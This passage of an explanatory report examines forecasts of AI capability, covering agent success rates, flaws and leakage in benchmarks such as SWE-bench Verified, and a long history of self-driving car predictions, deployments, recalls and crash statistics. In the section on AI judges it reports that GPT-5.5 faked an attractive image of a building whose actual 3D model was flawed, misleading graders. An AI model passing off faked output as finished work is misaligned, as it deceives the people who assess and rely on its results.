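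Figures from daily work are lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam calculates from the same company's data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even when he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. He concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, by a factor of 33 in OpenAI's case.

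"Sixteen minutes" and "nearly half of three-hour tasks" can both describe the same agents, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The length of task an agent can handle therefore depends heavily on how much failure an employer will tolerate. An agent that completes three-hour tasks half the time is well worth using if checking the result takes five minutes. But even an 80 percent success rate is far too low if a mistake would go unnoticed and do harm.

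Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, which tend to be tidier than real ones. Naam has a good case that the benchmark lengths do not carry over to ordinary work. But the success rate on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, which doesn't suggest that AI is reaching a limit.

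### Do benchmarks mislead?

Landgrebe and Smith argue more broadly that high scores largely reflect developers' skill at getting them. Test questions leak into the training data, some tests are badly made, and companies choose which results to publish. They cite Goodhart's law, which is popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software on which the best models scored close to 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

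These two faults distort the score in opposite directions, since a model scores too high when it remembers a solution and too low when a test rejects correct code. If the tests for all 82 flawed problems rejected correct answers, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent. The audit is a good reason to distrust the score, but it does not establish that the models were worse than they looked.

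Landgrebe and Smith also point to a newer version, SWE-bench Pro, which includes software that is not public. Leading models at first scored about 23 percent on it, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on the older test. They acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so leaked answers account for only part of the drop. They say in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review their output carefully, which roughly matches the results of tests on real work.

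Their charge is strongest where one AI system grades another. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the Remote Labor Index, and the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three, The Decoder reports. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in professional software, and current agents are particularly bad at using such software.

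But leaked answers cannot explain a counterexample that nobody had found before, or the results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with anything missing from their training. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that prediction. Landgrebe and Smith do concede the main logical point, that a bad benchmark cannot show that an ability is absent, let alone impossible.

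### What kind of gap is left?

The most common failure in these tests is work that is mostly but not entirely right. Nothing suggests that missed details and badly operated software are fundamental limits. They look like matters of pace, because the share of finished work keeps rising on nearly every test with more than one round of results.

Poor judgement could be a limit of the current training method. When GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, it lacked a good researcher's suspicion that a surprising result might be a mistake. Developers have few examples of well-placed suspicion to train a model on, and no quick way to score it. But models don't always do worse on work that is harder to score. Code is usually easier to test than judgement, yet OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models, compared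 with 79 percent of those that involved monitoring training runs.

Repeating the measurement over several more generations of models would help to tell the two kinds of limit apart. If the best models still achieve only about 15 percent of the gain from a human invention while their scores on everything else keep rising, that would be a good reason to look for a different method. So far there has been only one measurement, with one invention.

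## When was driving expected to be automated, and what has happened?

Driving has been the subject of more forecasts with specific dates than most other kinds of work. Many of those dates have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### From a left turn to a self-driving Prius

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to work out which tasks computers would take over from people. They separated work with known rules, such as arithmetic, from work that depends on recognising patterns, much as Autor did ten years later when he wrote about Polanyi's paradox. Driving in traffic was one of their examples of a task that would stay human. To turn left across oncoming traffic, a driver has to judge how fast each car is approaching, guess whether one will slow down, and watch for people crossing the side street. Levy and Murnane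 found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce this behaviour (quoted in Frey and Osborne, 2013).

This was a careful judgement. The MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee thought technology had since overtaken the book, but in a passage collected in *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, they still said it had been by far the best work on its topic when it came out.

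The evidence in 2004 also supported Levy and Murnane. In March of that year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles along 150 miles of desert road. The best vehicle travelled about seven miles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). But when DARPA repeated the contest 18 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took 6 hours and 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014), an average of about 19 miles an hour.

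The desert courses had no ordinary traffic, so in 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a staged city, where the vehicles had to merge, park and handle intersections among other moving cars. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won in just over four hours.

In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne contrasted this announcement with Levy and Murnane's left-turn example, published only six years earlier, and argued that truck driving "will soon be automated".

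That was too quick, because Google's cars still had a person at the wheel, ready to take over. They were good evidence that a computer could make the turn, but a company that wants to remove the driver also has to be confident about all the other situations in which the driver might be needed. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless service to the general public until ten years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

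The obstacle Levy and Murnane described was also a limit of one method, programming a car with explicit rules. Nobody has written a complete set of rules for driving in traffic, but today's self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks that learn from examples.

### What people predicted

Companies gave some of the earliest dates. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have driverless cars, without steering wheels or pedals, in commercial ride services by 2021. It missed the date, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing the technology for them.

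Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made a new prediction almost every year. In 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said that people could sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he predicted that a million Teslas would be on the road in 2020 with hardware so reliable that nobody would need to pay attention.

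In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post from May 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted these predictions and repeated one of his own. He predicted that on December 31, 2020, no Tesla taxis without a human safety driver would be taking paying members of the public to destinations of their choice on regular streets among other cars. He was right. Tesla did not launch its taxi service until June 2025, and even then it had safety drivers in the cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

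Brooks was less accurate about how driverless cars would come into use. He thought they would probably need changes to the roads and ways for vehicles to communicate with one another. The driverless taxis now in service share ordinary streets with ordinary cars.

Some people in the industry expected slower progress than Musk did. Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, said in 2017 that making left turns safe would take five to ten years, according to *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017). He thought the hardest part was predicting what other people on the road were thinking. The same year, a National Academies committee wrote that heavy investment suggested the technology would mature and spread "over the coming years".

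Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. By 2019 he was running his own self-driving company, Aurora, and talked of a gradual change "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this to mean that a car able to drive anywhere was 30 to 50 years away. A reader disagreed, citing other interviews from around the same time. In one, Urmson expected small services within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In another, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years.

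In 2020, a research brief for MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future concluded that driverless systems would need at least a decade to spread over large areas. By 2021, several of the promised dates had passed, and some commentators were suggesting that fully self-driving cars might never arrive. A reader who replied to Brooks in 2019 had already called a fully autonomous car without a steering wheel "sci-fi and fantasy".

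| Who and when | Forecast | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Driving in traffic stays with people | None | Wrong wherever driverless taxis run |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Truck driving is automated | "Soon" | A small number of driverless trucks on set routes |
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas have complete autonomy | 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars in ride services | 2021 | Missed |
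| Pratt, 2017 | Cars turn left safely | 2022–2027 | Roughly right |
| National Academies, 2017 | The technology matures and spreads | The coming years | Right, but vague |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas that need no attention | 2020 | Missed |
| Brooks, 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis | End of 2020 | Right |
| Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | 2024 | Missed |
| Urmson, 2019 | Small services, then a gradual phase-in | 2024, then 2049–2069 | Right about the services, otherwise open |
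| MIT brief, 2020 | Driverless systems cover large areas | 2030 or later | Open |
| Some commentators, 2021 | Fully self-driving cars may never arrive | None | Open |

These forecasts are well known, and people tend to remember the embarrassing ones, so they are not a random sample. Musk and Ford had the most to gain from an early date, and both missed by years. Urmson knew the technology as well as anyone, and he was right about when services would start but much too optimistic about how large they would be. The 2017 committee and the doubters of 2021 are hard to fault, mainly because they named no date.

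### Where driverless taxis run now

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* notes that the company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week earlier this year. In eight cities, teenagers can ride without an adult if their account is linked to a parent's or guardian's.

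The most detailed figures come from California, where companies have to report to a regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50 percent more than a year before. From July to September, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9 percent of them without a rider. Although nobody was at the wheel, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in those three months, or about once every 206 miles.

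Waymo's service area is also growing quickly. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

Tesla now has a real driverless service too, but with much less experience. By the end of September its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Waymo's had driven more than 200 million. The two services look much closer in number of cars. In mid-November Texas had 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos registered for driverless operation, Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. Even if all those Teslas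 were, they would be about 0.15 percent of the million that Musk predicted for 2020.

Tesla offers driverless rides only in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its taxis still have a safety driver, as California's rules require. In October, the service ran mainly on low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways.

Some of Tesla's taxis are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. The public has been able to hail them in Austin since September and in Dallas since November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Brooks's reader had called this fantasy in 2019.

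The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) says it reaches 30 cities worldwide, but these include London and Hong Kong, where it is only testing. It carries passengers without a driver in Dubai and in Shenzhen, where such rides rose by about 170 percent in a single quarter. The fleet covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) from July to September, less than Waymo drove in California alone. Unlike "driverless" trips, "autonomous" ones can include a safety operator on board. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, have also run driverless taxis.

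### Trucks

Truck driving has taken longer to automate than taxi driving, even though it looks easier because most of the work is on highways and along known routes. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects, and sees only "signs of life" now, 13 years after Frey and Osborne predicted that automation would come "soon".

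The clearest sign of progress is Urmson's company, Aurora, which hauls freight for customers with nobody behind the wheel. By early October it had covered more than 500,000 driverless miles. Its fleet was still only about 30 trucks, on set routes such as the interstate between Dallas and Houston, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*. The trucks can change lanes to give a stopped vehicle more room, but they cannot sound their horns.

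Trucking rules also assume a driver is present. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, the driver has to get out and place warning triangles around it. Federal regulators recently allowed driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, despite objections from trucker and safety groups, as Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports.

Aurora expects to have 200 trucks by the end of the year and more than 30,000 by 2030. Going from 30 trucks to 30,000 takes about ten doublings, which means doubling every five months if the company has until the end of 2030. Urmson's forecast of tens of thousands of driverless vehicles by 2024 is a reason to be cautious about this one, although he now has a working product and orders from freight companies.

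### Suspensions and recalls

Services have also shrunk, and one has disappeared. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to run driverless taxis throughout San Francisco. Two months later, the state suspended the company's permits because a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo has kept going, but it issued at least four recalls in 2026. For a fleet that one company owns, a recall usually means a software update, often with limits on where the cars may drive until the update is ready.

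| Recall in 2026 | What the cars might do | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May | Slow down for a flooded road but fail to stop | 3,791 |
| June | Enter closed construction zones on freeways | 3,871 |
| November | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | 4,488 |
| November | Move off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 4,488 |

The flood recall came after an empty car drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The recall over traffic officers goes back to a May 8 collision described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A Waymo stopped when an officer waved for it to stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. A human driver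 would presumably have remembered the instruction. Waymo says it finished updating its cars on November 6.

Problems on freeways have been harder to fix. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into construction zones, and started again at the end of July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

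According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway driving in its other cities too. Waymo's recall filing lists 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

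Waymo passengers could ride on freeways in five metropolitan areas in October, but in none of them by late November. The company's cars still run normally on California's other streets.

Federal investigators are also examining incidents in which the cars passed stopped school buses. Most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These incidents do not show whether the cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers, which depends on crash rates.

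### What counts as automated driving?

Every driverless service has an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours that engineers designed its cars to handle. On the scale engineers use, a Level 4 car needs no driver within its domain, and a Level 5 car can drive itself on any road at any time. All the services running in 2026 are at Level 4. When Musk promised complete autonomy, people took him to mean Level 5.

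Whether driving has been automated depends on which of these milestones one has in mind:

| Milestone | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The public can use a driverless service somewhere | Reached in 2020 |
| Driverless services run in many large cities | Reached in the United States and China |
| People can buy a car that never needs a driver's attention within a limited area | Tesla is aiming for its first deliveries this month |
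| A car can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could | Not reached |
| Most new cars can drive themselves without supervision | Not reached |
| Most driving is driverless | Not reached, by a very wide margin |

The private cars in the third row are Cybercabs. Tesla is offering them to selected customers for $29,990 plus $299 a month, with deliveries in the five Texas cities where its taxis already run. Owners of other Teslas may be able to send them out unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but again only inside the taxi zones. These plans are much narrower than Musk's expectation that Teslas would be able to drive anywhere by 2017.

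Weather is one reason the fourth milestone has not been met. Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states, and Waymo's northernmost service is in Denver, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). As for the last milestone, Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover the 200 million miles Waymo has ever driven in about half an hour.

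Two people who made conflicting forecasts about driverless cars in 2015 can both claim to have been right, unless they agreed then on what would count. Someone who predicted driverless cars by 2020 can cite Phoenix, where members of the public were riding with nobody at the wheel before the end of that year. Someone who said they wouldn't come before 2040 can reply that no car can yet drive everywhere, and that the most experienced company has just had to take its cars off the freeways.

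Even Brooks's post contains two tests, and Waymo now passes only one. It passes the test in his prediction about Tesla because it has no safety driver, takes paying passengers where they ask to go, and uses regular streets. But Brooks also wrote that a service is not really a taxi service unless ordinary people can go anywhere a taxi would take them today. Someone in Los Angeles who wants to take the freeway or leave the service area still needs a car with a driver.

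The choice of milestone also affects forecasts about other work. Brooks argued that a machine with general human-level intelligence would have to be able to drive, so if self-driving cars were 30 to 50 years away, general intelligence was at least as far off. In one survey he had given 2200 as the year for its arrival, and he later said he wished he had answered 2300.

Urmson's 30 to 50 years was at least partly an estimate of how long driverless vehicles would take to spread, which depends on much more than whether a machine can drive. The argument is sound if he meant the time until a machine could first drive anywhere. The United States has roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buys about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take around 18 years even if every new car could already drive itself. That delay would have nothing to do with how hard it is to build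 a machine that can drive, or one that can do everything else people do.

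## Why did driverless cars take so long after the first good demonstrations?

Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still "not even near done".

Karpathy thinks driverless cars took so long because, for some tasks, a demonstration is easy but a product is very hard, especially when failures can do serious harm. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, 34 years before the public could hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix. He thinks the same is true of serious software, because one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

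### What a perfect ride can show

Suppose Karpathy's ride was 30 miles long. A car that failed seriously once every 1,000 miles would complete it without a fault 97 percent of the time, and a car that failed once every million miles would almost always complete it. A passenger couldn't tell which car they were in. But a company with 1,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would have 100 serious failures a day at the higher rate and one every ten days at the lower rate.

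Similarly, according to testimony from RAND, the road test for a driving licence could show that a self-driving car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. A short test works better for people because the examiner can assume they have knowledge that it doesn't cover. For example, a 17-year-old who parks well also knows that a child may follow a ball into the street, but a machine that parks equally well may not account for this.

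### Rare cases

A National Academies committee thought the bottleneck for driverless cars was planning and reasoning about unexpected events, since computer perception had already made great progress. It gave the example of a ladder lying in the road. A camera can often detect the ladder, but the car then has to work out whether it can change lanes or must brake, and braking could cause a rear-end collision. In the committee's other example, a construction site hides oncoming traffic, and the car may have to edge forward to see without moving into the path of another vehicle.

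An invented example shows why such cases take so long to deal with. Suppose a car fails every time it meets one of these situations:

| Number of different situations | How often each one occurs | Failures they cause together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once per 10,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles |
| 100 | Once per million miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 | Once per 100 million miles | One per 100,000 miles |

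Fixing the ten most common situations makes the car about ten times as reliable. The next tenfold improvement requires fixing 100 more, each of which test cars encounter only once per million miles on average. Each situation in the last row is so rare that Waymo's cars would have encountered it about three times in the 271.3 million miles they had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

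Karpathy calls this process a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, and one that works 99 percent has its second. In his experience, each nine takes the same amount of work. In the table, each nine takes more work than the last because every situation needs its own fix. Karpathy's rule is more plausible if one fix can cover many situations. For example, a car that avoids any solid object in its lane doesn't need separate fixes for ladders, mattresses and sofas.

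### How long ten doublings take

Going from one serious failure per 1,000 miles to one per million is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. The time this takes depends on how quickly reliability doubles:

| Reliability doubles every | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 12 months | 10 years |
| 24 months | 20 years |

These figures are only an illustration, and real progress is unlikely to be so regular, but Karpathy's account gives a rough idea of the pace. He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, though he wasn't sure of the number, and that there were more to go. Three nines would be a thousandfold improvement, or a doubling about every six months. Two would mean a doubling about every nine months, and at that rate ten doublings would take about seven and a half years.

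The reliability a company needs also depends on how many cars it plans to run. In Ross's interview *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*, Gill Pratt of Toyota recalled estimating, after he took the job in 2015, that the company's cars together drive 10 billion miles a year. At one serious failure per million miles, such a fleet would have 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. Pratt concluded that making the cars good enough would take a long time.

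### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A company also has to find out whether its cars are reliable enough. If failures occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

A tester therefore needs 3 million miles without a failure to show that a car fails less than once per million miles. By the same formula, a 30-mile ride without a failure shows only that the car fails less than once per 10 miles.

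Deaths are so rare per mile driven that it takes a great deal of driving to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, two researchers at RAND, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

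Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, found that demonstrating a car's reliability could in some cases take hundreds of billions of miles, and that the test fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Companies also keep changing their software, and it is unclear how much the miles driven with an old version reveal about the new one.

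It takes fewer miles to measure the rate of more common events, such as injuries. RAND put injuries in 2015 at 78 per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. But a car that causes few injuries isn't necessarily good at avoiding the worst crashes.

Researchers are also looking for ways to avoid most of the test driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes a set of 118 test cases, each lasting 15 seconds, for a total of less than half an hour, and a formula for estimating the accident rate from the results. But the estimate is only as good as the choice of cases, and it is hard to choose cases that represent dangers nobody has thought of.

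Waymo collected much of its evidence by running a taxi service, at first in a small area. Judging by its recent pace, Waymo must have passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026, nearly six years after the service opened to the public.

### What the crash records show

Waymo's newest peer-reviewed crash study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's cars with people driving in the same areas, using police reports and estimates of how far people drive. Among the 11 crash types it examines, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, as Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

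Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. The table gives the number of crashes in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
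| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Altogether, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than expected. It had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where 58 were expected. The reduction in rear-end crashes is the smallest in the table, probably because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent study is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off,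 for instance, but usually not if someone had complained of pain and then left.

By this standard, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

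The judgements could be biased in Waymo's favor, because they rely on descriptions the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to classify similar descriptions and found that they often left out important facts. In 46 percent of crashes where the official record named a police agency, the description did not mention the police, and the model classified the crash as one where nobody would have called them. But even if Teoh and colleagues missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37 percent below the human rate.

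In San Francisco, the estimated crash rate for human drivers depends heavily on the comparison group. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make no such adjustments, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's method should better match the streets its cars use, but it requires the company to make more choices. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, a little over half the human rate even by Teoh and colleagues' lower estimate.

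Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 were empty. Jang found that a much smaller share of crashes caused an injury when the car was driverless than when a person was driving, and that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Fitzgerald's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog, 2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Crashes per mile can therefore overstate the benefit. If nearly half the miles in the IIHS study were driven without a rider, as in California this summer, its cars would have had about 2.5 crashes per million miles with a rider, still roughly 40 percent below the human rate per mile.

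Streetsblog mainly objects that "safer than humans" is a low bar, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, but insurance records allow a comparison with people driving newer cars, which have better safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving the latest cars. Those safety features therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

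None of these figures include cases where a car blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The IIHS study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. There were no fatal crashes in its 50 million Waymo miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

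### What held the cars back

Perception caused part of the delay. Wolfram Burgard, who worked with Pratt at Toyota, explained that cameras help a car identify objects, lidar (a laser sensor) measures their distance, and radar measures their speed. Combining these readings can be hard, so a car may struggle to tell a real person from one painted on the side of a truck. The neural networks also needed far more data than companies had expected.

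Pratt explained why prediction was harder with the example of people waiting at a street corner. A driver expects a mother holding her child's hand to wait at a red light, but is less sure that two teenagers with skateboards will. Pratt argued that drivers know this because they understand people, while a neural network would need suitable examples, and engineers would have to know which ones to collect. He had no solution at the time. Waymo's low rate of injuries to pedestrians suggests that a car can now predict their behaviour well enough for ordinary city driving, whether or not it understands them.

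Companies also made the task easier by limiting the conditions in which their cars drive, known as the operational design domain. Pratt expected driverless cars to appear first at low speeds in cities, where a car can avoid many collisions by stopping. Waymo maps its streets in detail beforehand, so its cars don't have to work out every lane as they go. But a road crew can make a map out of date in minutes by putting out cones.

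When a Waymo can't handle a situation, it can stop and request help from a remote worker. The worker might choose a lane or draw a path, which the car then follows on its own. Karpathy argued that such services still rely on people and have just "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Waymo's reports to California indicate that its cars stop for help every 206 miles. If a car averages 20 miles an hour and waits three minutes each time, which are both guesses, it needs help for about half a percent of its driving time. One worker could then look after roughly 200 cars, as long as they didn't all get stuck at once. Most of the driver's work has gone, but what remains includes some of the hardest decisions.

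Remote help can turn a possible crash into a delay, but only if the car recognises that it needs help and can stop safely. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, which may be why freeways have been so difficult even though they have few pedestrians or dogs. The Waymos that entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 in November also failed to recognise the problem in time.

Cost also slowed deployment. In 2025 Karpathy thought Waymo had so few cars because they weren't economical. Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, about 42 percent fewer sensors than the previous one. Waymo puts the hardware cost at under $20,000 a vehicle, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. Cheaper cars also help engineers learn faster, because a company can run more of them and encounter rare situations sooner. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a fleet of 100 will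 encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation every 100 days on average, while a fleet of 10,000 will encounter one every day.

Regulation probably explains little of the wait before 2020. Arizona, where Waymo opened its first driverless service, had unusually light rules, yet the public still waited six years after Karpathy's ride. California's regulators later stopped Cruise's service and Waymo's freeway driving, but they acted after the cars had made dangerous mistakes, so those delays are hard to separate from the problem of reliability.

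A single crash can also badly damage public trust. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Teoh and colleagues write that her death and the Cruise crash in San Francisco were enough to shut down the two companies' programmes. Pratt suspected that people forgive human drivers more easily because they can imagine making the same mistake. The Governors Highway Safety Association complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If the public insists on cars ten times as safe as human drivers, engineers need more than three extra doublings in safety, which would take over three years at one doubling a year.

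### Was any of this a limit in principle?

Nothing in this history suggests that machines cannot, in principle, drive as well as a person. Better sensors, more data and cheaper hardware have already reduced several of the obstacles, and rules and public attitudes can change. Pratt, though cautious, said there was no sign that the task was impossible.

Some limits in principle apply to any driver. If a mattress falls off the car in front, there may be no time to stop. Test-driving also has a limit in principle, because the required distance, 3/r, grows without end as *r* approaches zero. No number of miles can show that a car will never fail, and nobody can show that about a human driver either.

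Sceptics can accept all this and still deny that a taxi service in selected cities shows that cars can drive themselves everywhere. Waymo chose where its cars would drive. Its crash comparison excludes freeways, and the company acknowledges that the cities involved have no appreciable snow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places or other companies. Karpathy will consider the job finished when people no longer need a driving licence. If companies start with the easier roads, the remaining ones will be harder, and past progress will be a poor guide to how long they will take.

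This is a good reason not to extrapolate from Phoenix to every road in the world, but it isn't evidence of a fundamental limit. A person who drives well in Phoenix may also be dangerous on an icy mountain road until they have practised. The important question is how much new engineering each new place needs. If every town took as much work as the first city, driverless cars might never be worth running in most of them, even if machines could learn to handle every road.

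The evidence on this is mixed. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies had found crash rates 64 and 55 percent below those of human drivers, so Waymo seems to have stayed about as safe while its service area grew. The company can also now open several new areas within a week, but it has had to stop carrying passengers on freeways twice this year. Its cars in Denver will soon face a snowy winter, which should be a harder test than another warm city because snow hides lane markings, interferes with sensors and makes roads slippery all at once.

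## Why do forecasts of the remaining progress differ by decades?

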